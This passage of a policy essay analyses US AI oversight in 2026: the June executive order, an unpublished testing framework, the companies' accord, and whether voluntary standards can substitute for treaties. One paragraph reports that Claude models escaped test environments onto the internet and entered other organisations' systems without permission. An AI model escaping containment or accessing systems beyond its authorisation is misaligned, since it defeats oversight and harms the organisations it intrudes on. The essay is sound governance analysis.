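### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route for testing, separate from the centre's agreements. Under the order, the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' advanced hacking abilities. The NSA administers the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, has only a consulting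 role. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft omitted even that role.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains what the order expects of a developer. The steps are roughly these:

1. The developer asks the government whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model".
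2. The government compares the model's hacking abilities with a classified threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of systems such as power grids.
5. The developer gives the model to those partners, and releases it to the public when it chooses.

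The 30 days are therefore a maximum, and they come before the release to trusted partners, not directly before the public release. BGR reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. A short window limits what testers can learn, especially about an agent that works on a task for days, but every extra week costs the developer sales and gives competitors time to catch up.

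Developers can refuse to take part. Both the May draft and the final order rule out requiring approval before sale, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance of new models. Before the May draft, some officials had compared their plans to a Food and Drug Administration for AI, which would have required such approval.

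Some observers doubt that the arrangement is as voluntary as the text suggests. Ropes & Gray call it voluntary "in form". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before every release of an advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company that hopes for federal contracts has reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. But outsiders can rely less on informal pressure than on a law, because they can't tell what the government asked for, which companies gave in or whether those companies then complied.

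The order's threshold is based on what a model can do, while California's law on frontier models and the EU's AI Act use computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A developer can calculate how much computing power its model used, and an outsider can estimate it. A threshold based on capability is better in principle, since a small model can be good at hacking. But a developer cannot tell from public documents whether the order covers its model, so it has to ask the government.

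### The unpublished framework of August 2026

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day the White House discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were no plans to publish the text and that only companies that might take part would see it. It seems to have remained unpublished in early December.

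*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies have complained. Their objection is reasonable, because a company that sees the framework in August can design its autumn release around it, while a competitor without access may not learn of a requirement until its own model is ready.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. If the NSA published its hacking challenges, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer reliably measure the models' hacking ability. Attackers could also learn which weaknesses the government worries about. But the government could publish other parts of the framework, such as the length of the review, the rules for choosing trusted partners and how it handles a bad result, without revealing the questions.

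### The companies' accord with the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a further voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump posted the two-page text on his social network, Truth Social, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, while the document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its terms at length. Each company commits to four layers of checks:

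- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find

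The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The text says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". None of the four layers involves NIST or its testing centre.

The mention of hacking was a response to recent events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents during testing. Testing can therefore be dangerous, which is a reason to examine how a company runs its tests as well as the results.

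The external audit is the most useful of the four layers because it brings in someone from outside the company. But the accord sets no threshold for an unacceptable model, includes no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor, and gives the public no right to read the audit. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001.

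Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. It is therefore hard to attribute any later good behaviour to the accord, as with the White House commitments of 2023. For instance, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

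Experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California saw it as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including the freedom to develop better safety methods. Robin Jia of the same university questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's point about the race is the hardest for supporters to answer, because auditing each company separately does not reduce the competitive pressure between them.

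In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the force's job is to put the accord into practice, and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. By early December, the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. This is the first part of the accord that an outsider could check, by seeing whether each company has an auditor on 1 January.

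| | Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Framework under the June 2026 order | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | The NIST centre, sometimes with Britain's institute | The NSA, with classified benchmarks | The company and an auditor it hires |
| What it covers | Hacking, biology, AI development and safeguards in the published tests | Advanced hacking abilities | The company's own controls |
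| What the public can read | Some evaluations, until the centre stopped publishing | The order, but not the framework or the threshold | The two-page text |
| Who decides on release | The company | The company | The company |

### The dispute over independence

The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has become closely involved in running it. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, Lutnick invited the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre in about April 2026. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official spoke of coordination problems.

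On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. Anonymous sources call for some caution, but their account is consistent with The Information's earlier report about the three officials, which cited someone in the White House.

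The centre's leadership was already weak. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Critics fear that politicians could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

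A test with links to the government can still be reliable. Britain's institute is part of a government department, and so was the American one when it published its reports on o1 and Claude. Readers could judge those reports because they described the tasks and gave the scores. The end of publication is therefore the more serious change, and Congress began asking about it in August. If the centre finds a dangerous flaw and does not publish it, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer fixed it or whether an official asked for a milder conclusion.

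Three proposals in Congress would give testing a basis in law, though none had passed into law at the start of December. Hashim and colleagues say they share a basic structure, in which a new regulator within the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models.

### What other countries gain

Foreign users benefit when a developer fixes a flaw, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. A ChatGPT Agent user in Lisbon got the same fix in 2025 as one in Boston, without any action by Portugal's government. If the company that supplies the triage chatbot's language model corrects a fault after an American test, the hospital in Munich benefits too. But the hospital may never learn about the fault, in which case it can't check whether its chatbot gave patients bad advice before the fix.

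Governments can also learn from one another's methods. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1. They examined its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and its tendency to make up facts that were not in a text it was given.

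Joint tests are useful partly because small choices can change a score. Two institutes may word a question differently, allow a different number of attempts or disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Results can also depend on the language used. In a later exercise led by Singapore, testers tried models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, and found that safeguards worked better in some than in others. An American institute testing only in English could have missed this.

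The network has continued with less visible American leadership. The named participants in its 2025 exercise on AI agents came from eight countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

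Shared methods do not give members access to unreleased models. Llama's weights were already public, so Kenya's testers could study it as easily as America's. To test a closed model before release, an institute needs the developer's permission. Britain's institute got permission for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has the staff and money to make use of it. A smaller country has to wait for the release or rely on someone else's published results, and the American centre no longer provides them.

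The classified benchmarks are even less useful abroad. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model falls just below its threshold. A Kenyan ministry could not repeat the test, find out how close the model came, or judge whether a level of risk that the US government accepts would be acceptable for Kenya's banks. It also could not know whether any Kenyan organisation could become a trusted partner, since the order does not define the term. Close allies may receive some of this information through intelligence channels, but that would not help the many countries without access to those channels.

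ISO's experts distrusted the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck even though they could study the designs, but foreign experts cannot study the benchmarks. The agency may also have its own interests, since it might want to use a hacking ability that worries a foreign government.

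## Whether voluntary standards can replace a binding agreement

A Kenyan ministry cannot make the US government share the NSA's test results, and NIST's guidance gives it no right to ask for them. A treaty could require the US to share them. Voluntary standards can achieve much of what a treaty would where everyone gains from following the same rule, as with encryption, but they are a poor substitute where a developer or government gains by breaking a rule that its rivals keep. Several of the worst risks from frontier models involve this incentive.

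### What a binding agreement would supply

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer in either country would release a model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. For the promise to restrain anyone, the two governments would need five things:

- agreed limits, meaning the same test and the same pass mark in both countries
- participation by rivals, since a limit on one country's developers would mostly help the other's
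- verification, so that each government can find out whether the other's developers comply
- consequences for a breach, such as losing access to chips or markets
- a costly exit, so that neither government leaves as soon as the limit becomes inconvenient

The spread of NIST's guidance supplies little of this:

| What an agreement needs | What voluntary use of NIST guidance supplies |
|---|---|
| Agreed limits | None, because each user sets its own risk tolerance |
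| Participation by rivals | Anyone can use the text, but no state has promised to |
| Verification | None by NIST; its testing centre needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model |
| Consequences for a breach | Only those that a contract, a court or a national law adds |
| Costly exit | None; a user can stop without telling anyone |

Few treaties do well on all five. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors, but a member can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. A fair comparison measures voluntary standards against existing treaties, including the weak ones.

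### A coordination game and a race

Two simple games show why some rules need enforcement and others don't. In the first, two developers, A and B, choose between two formats for reporting AI incidents. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they choose the same format and 1 if they choose different ones. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
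| A uses format 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both developers use format 1, a developer that switches alone reduces its own payoff from 3 to 1, so no one has to enforce the standard by punishing those who switch. They may still disagree about which format to adopt, and whoever publishes a good one first has an advantage.

In the second game, each developer can hold a powerful model back for safety work or race to release it.

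| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Publishing a guide that recommends holding back doesn't change these payoffs.

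A penalty does. Suppose an inspector catches a racer with probability *p* and the racer then loses *F*. Racing is now worth 4 − *pF* against a rival that holds back, and 1 − *pF* against one that races. Holding back is the better choice in both cases if

*p* × *F* > 1.

With a penalty of 5, a 10 per cent chance of detection gives an expected penalty, *pF*, of 0.5, which is too little, while a 25 per cent chance gives 1.25, which is enough. If either the penalty or the chance of detection is zero, raising the other has no effect. The required *pF* also rises with the value of winning alone. If that value were 10 instead of 4, *pF* would have to exceed 7 to keep a developer from breaking a rule that its rival was keeping.

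Restraint can survive without a formal penalty if the same developers face each other repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A developer that races first gets 4 in that round and 1 in each round after, instead of 3 every time. Racing first leaves it worse off on average if the chance of another round is always more than one in three. This is the best theoretical argument for informal restraint, but it requires each developer to see what the other does. It also fails if racing first gives a developer such a large lead that there is no next round.

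The payoffs could be wrong, too. If racing would probably produce a system that nobody can control, winning alone might be worth 2, not 4. Each developer would then prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, because holding back together is worth 3. If it expected the other to race, it would still race, because it would get 1 instead of 0. Shared tests and open reporting could then be very valuable even without penalties, because they would give each developer reasons to trust the other.

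### Which AI risks fit which game

| Risk | Who gains by breaking a shared rule | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and test results that other countries cannot compare | Almost nobody | Coordination |
| A faulty update to a model that hospitals rely on | A developer that saves on testing, though it may lose customers | Mainly a matter for national law |
| Criminals using a model for cyberattacks or weapons | A developer that skips safeguards | Race between developers |
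| Military use of AI | The state with the stronger weapons | Race between states |
| Loss of control over an AI that improves itself | Whoever is ahead, unless the system also harms its maker | Race, or a problem of trust |

Voluntary standards may do little to prevent criminal misuse, even when most developers adopt them. A common documentation format provides most of its benefit if nine in ten developers use it, but if nine in ten equally capable models refuse to help with a cyberattack, a criminal can use the tenth. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so they might agree on how to prevent misuse before they agree on military AI.

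Developers' arguments suggest that they see themselves in a race. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, AI companies objected in 2026 that mandatory testing before release would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms that had no such requirement. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that by September, several American industry leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown because they feared losing control of self-improving systems. The two positions are compatible, because someone who fears the technology but expects rivals to press on will oppose a rule that binds only their side and welcome one that binds everyone.

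Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described both a shared risk and looming competition between the US and China. Nobody knows the real payoffs, but a government that is unsure whether it faces a race or a problem of trust has reason to want verification, which helps in both cases.

### The case for substitution

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal judge how hard or soft a rule is by how binding it is, how precise it is, and how much power states have given a third party to interpret and apply it. They argue that softer rules are often the better choice in their own right, because they are quicker to negotiate and limit governments' independence less. Softer rules also let governments learn before they commit, which suits AI because nobody is sure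 which precautions work.

NIST has produced AI guidance faster than the Council of Europe has brought a treaty into force. NIST produced the Generative AI Profile about nine months after a presidential order called for it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, began negotiating its AI convention in 2022 and opened it for signature in September 2024, but the convention was still not in force by late October 2026. It is also slower to revise, because under the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, whereas NIST can change its guidance by itself.

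Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues for international standards bodies. Cihon points out that these bodies have already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and can help experts from rival states agree. Other institutions can then enforce the agreed standards through purchasing, trade rules or national law. Shared standards might also build trust between developers who would otherwise suspect each other of cutting corners.

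A voluntary text can also give governments a starting point when they suddenly want a treaty. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that might cross borders. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments used them as the basis for a binding convention on early notification, which they adopted that September. Five months would have been very little time to draft one from scratch. NIST's practices for incidents during AI training could be used in a similar way after an AI disaster, because negotiators would at least have definitions to work from.

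This is a good case for writing voluntary standards, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. Abbott and Snidal expect governments to prefer hard law when cheating would be tempting, costly to others and difficult to detect, which roughly fits the AI race. Their theory also concerns arrangements between states, and the AI RMF is softer than most of what they discuss because no foreign government has agreed to it. The convention after Chernobyl covered notification, which fits the coordination game fairly well. Governments did not agree on a convention about reactor safety itself until 1994, and even that relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

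Cihon's argument depends on someone else enforcing the standards. In *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant collected 634 soft law programmes worldwide. They found publicly mentioned enforcement or implementation mechanisms for only about 30 per cent of them.

### The case against

Voluntary American guidance doesn't reliably reach the states that matter most in an AI race. Japan, Singapore and South Korea have compared their frameworks with NIST's AI RMF, but they are friendly governments whose companies trade heavily with the United States. There is no similar evidence for China or Russia. Even if the AI RMF spread to every country except China, it would not cover American developers' main rival.

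It also does little to limit development, because it mainly addresses the organisations that use AI. Wang found the same emphasis in guidance from Singapore and Japan and generally approves of it, but accepts that strong control over developers is justified for the most dangerous new capabilities. A hospital's refusal to buy a chatbot would not stop a developer from building a model that designs pathogens and using it only in its own laboratory.

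The most serious objection to voluntary standards may be that they give false reassurance. Britain's AI Security Institute has told its government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A company could therefore follow every recommendation sincerely and still release something dangerous. Inspectors under a treaty would also be limited to existing tests, but a treaty could forbid a release until better tests were available, while a voluntary standard leaves that decision to the developer.

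The reassurance can affect politicians as well as customers. The Next Web observes that the June 2026 order gives the White House a document to point to when people ask about AI oversight, and that it creates structures a later government could strengthen. A voluntary scheme could plausibly lead to a law or remove the pressure for one, and it is hard to know in advance which will happen.

The last objection is that the standards depend on one government. The White House has ordered deletions from the AI RMF and renamed its subject, and the testing centre has stopped publishing its results. Other countries had no vote on these changes. Powerful states can also damage a treaty by leaving or not paying, but they can't change its text for the other members on their own.

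### The Basel bank rules

Finance is a harder test of these arguments because banks are also in a race. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. A bank that holds less capital for each loan is more likely to fail and cause other banks to fail, but it can also lend more and undercut careful competitors, so each country is tempted to let its own banks hold less.

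The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and regulators, and its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 it agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule, even though it wasn't legally binding.

Pressure from two governments helped produce that agreement. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common capital standard and made clear that they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Japanese banks relied heavily on access to New York and London, and Japan joined the wider agreement. Investors added pressure later, because banks publish their capital ratios and lenders charge more to a bank that looks weak.

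The Basel rules are voluntary only for states. Once a country has written the 8 per cent capital minimum into its own law, its banks have to comply, and a regulator can fine them or close them. The AI RMF is voluntary for both states and developers. To copy Basel, the United States and other countries with frontier developers would each have to make the guidance a legal duty for their own developers.

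Even with that advantage, the results are mixed. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of about 11 per cent, far above the minimum, and went bankrupt within days. The ratio was only as reliable as the risk estimates behind it, some of which came from banks' own models. An AI developer that writes its own safety tests could give similar false reassurance.

Review by other countries has also had limited effect on large members. In 2014 the committee's reviewers graded the European Union "materially non-compliant" with the newer Basel III rules. The grade was embarrassing, but the EU kept most of its exceptions. Governments then agreed to apply the final part of Basel III from January 2023, and the United States, the EU and Britain all missed the date. As in the race game, each worried that its banks would lose business if it applied the rules first.

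### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has stronger penalties. Its 40 recommendations aren't a treaty either, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them through the FATF, which has about 40 members, or through regional bodies.

Its enforcement works in stages:

1. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws and visit it to see how well they work.
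2. The FATF publishes a report with a grade for each recommendation.
3. A country with serious weaknesses agrees to a plan and a timetable, and goes on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.
4. Banks elsewhere treat its customers as riskier, ask more questions or refuse their business.
5. The country comes off the list after inspectors confirm that it has carried out the plan.

The worst cases go on a "black list", which in recent years has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The penalties can be large. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that gray-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. In terms of the race game, inspections raise *p* and the banks supply *F*.

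Countries responded by changing their laws. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of the countries it had assessed satisfactorily met its technical requirements, up from 36 per cent in 2012. It also found that almost all of them were still only weakly or moderately effective at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering. This decoupling between law and practice happened under a system with inspectors and penalties, which the AI RMF lacks.

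The FATF system is also gentler on powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF did not put the country on its grey list. Congress passed a law to correct the problem in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2023, yet the FATF has not blacklisted it. An AI governance system modeled on the FATF would probably discipline Myanmar more effectively than the United States or China, where the frontier developers are.

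*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a new international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies, after checking how well each one regulates its AI developers. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. This would add the penalty that voluntary standards lack, and inspectors could use NIST's definitions and test methods. But the United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips, so they could easily exclude other countries, most of which would struggle to exclude them.

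### The EU AI Act

The EU already has binding rules for developers of the largest models, wherever they are based, if they sell in the EU. Since August 2025, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk has had to test it, reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the developer to restrict a model or take it off the market.

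A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, a developer that signs it must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted description of its safety framework within five business days of confirming the framework. The developer must also decide what level of risk is acceptable, give independent evaluators access to the model, and report its results. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold the model or, if the model is already on sale, restrict or withdraw it.

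The developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as under the AI RMF, but a regulator reads them, can question them and can impose a fine. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they still have duties under the Act. The code is the best current example of soft law working well, and it works because the Act is binding.

The Act falls short of a global agreement in other ways. It excludes military and national-security uses and most research done before a product goes on sale. A developer in California could avoid the Act by using a powerful model only inside its own company, or by selling it everywhere but Europe. The EU can also yield to competitive pressure, as it did when it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. That delay did not affect the rules for the largest models, and it required a public vote by the European Parliament and national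 governments rather than just an instruction to one agency.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the first AI treaty that aims to bind states generally. Its parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI. They must also adopt measures to identify and reduce risks. These measures must take account of severity and probability, include monitoring and documentation, and require testing before first use "where appropriate". Most of them resemble measures in the AI RMF. Each party must also set up an independent body to oversee compliance, and consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium.

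The convention is a weak check on frontier models. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU have chosen the first option, and Ukraine has chosen the second. A future American government could plausibly ratify the convention and name the AI RMF as one of its other measures, in which case the US would implement a binding treaty partly through voluntary guidance.

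Verification consists of reports that each state writes about itself, the first within two years of joining. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. A state can easily leave by sending a letter, and its obligations end three to four months later.

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, among them the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May at a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

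China has not signed the convention and cannot join on its own initiative. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the countries that helped draft the text may sign. Once the convention is in force, other countries can be invited to join, but only if every existing party consents. Although the treaty is formally binding, it therefore does not include both sides of the AI race.

### The United Nations and China

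The UN includes both the US and China but has so far offered mostly discussion. It launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) dates the first meeting to July 2026 in Geneva. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists subjects including safe development, the needs of poorer countries and ways to make national rules work together. A yearly meeting may help with the last of these, which is a coordination problem.

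In September 2026 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. A UN text could borrow a lot from NIST's and would remove the dependence on one government, but it would still need limits and inspectors to restrain an AI race.

China says it is open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It is also building its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, but not the United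 States. The organisation's announced aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. They include no limit on what a developer may build.

China's domestic standards are more specific than NIST's. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for public generative AI services, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, companies should test their models on samples from a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it ought to refuse. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies rely on it in the security assessment they file before a public launch.

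The AI RMF leaves out thresholds like these, which show that a government can set a pass mark for a language model. They also contradict the complaint that Chinese developers face no checks before release. However, the first risk on the committee's list is content that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass because it is politically cautious and still be good at hacking. Two countries with strict standards may therefore test for different things, and a crosswalk between the standards wouldn't make either country's limits apply in the other.

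### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the EU, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
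- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The proposal is strong on participation, because the G20 includes both main rivals, and it would improve verification if the independent experts had real access. It does not yet contain a limit, a penalty or a rule on leaving. The announcement doesn't say whether the compact would be legally binding, but G20 agreements normally are not. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which could help those that cannot test frontier models themselves.

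The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Britain would thus supply the first text, as NIST does with its zero drafts. Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids burdening British developers alone, but if the G20 fails to agree, Britain could have neither an international agreement nor a domestic law.

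| Initiative | Limits on frontier models | United States and China | Checks and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, without a fixed level of acceptable risk | Covers their companies if they sell in the EU | Regulator can demand information, fine and withdraw |
| Council of Europe convention | None specific | US signed but has not ratified; China absent | Self-reporting and negotiation |
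| UN Global Dialogue | None | China favours UN oversight; US opposes global governance | None |
| Shanghai organisation | None announced | China only | None announced |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Principles only | Both in the G20 | Independent experts; no penalty announced |

### The American position

The United States promotes its own standards abroad while opposing international control. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the White House's science adviser, told delegates "We totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that rules should be local. He also announced an initiative to develop open, industry-led standards for AI agents, and presented American technology as the "gold standard" that other countries should want to buy. On this view, standards help customers trust and connect to American products. This addresses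 the coordination game, but the speech proposes nothing to address the race.

Kratsios made a serious argument for the position, warning that a central authority could use safety as an excuse for tyrannical control, and that heavy rules favour established companies and leave poorer countries behind. International bodies can also give rivals influence. The 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. These arguments don't address an attack that starts in another country. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, an opinion piece, asks how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad caused with AI's help, which Kratsios's speech does not answer.

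At the UN on 22 September 2026, President Trump also rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Washington had also planned to ask G20 members not to create new oversight bodies for AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). If Washington maintains that position, the British compact will have to use existing institutions or do without inspectors.

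In practice, American officials leave more room for international coordination. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the government was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, though it had not yet decided how far to go. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September, even as Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

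An incident channel is easier to agree on than a limit because both sides usually gain from using it. If an AI agent from an American laboratory accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, both governments would want Beijing to know that it was not an attack. Voluntary standards could supply the common terms they would need to describe what happened and how serious it was, but the channel would not stop either country from building such an agent.
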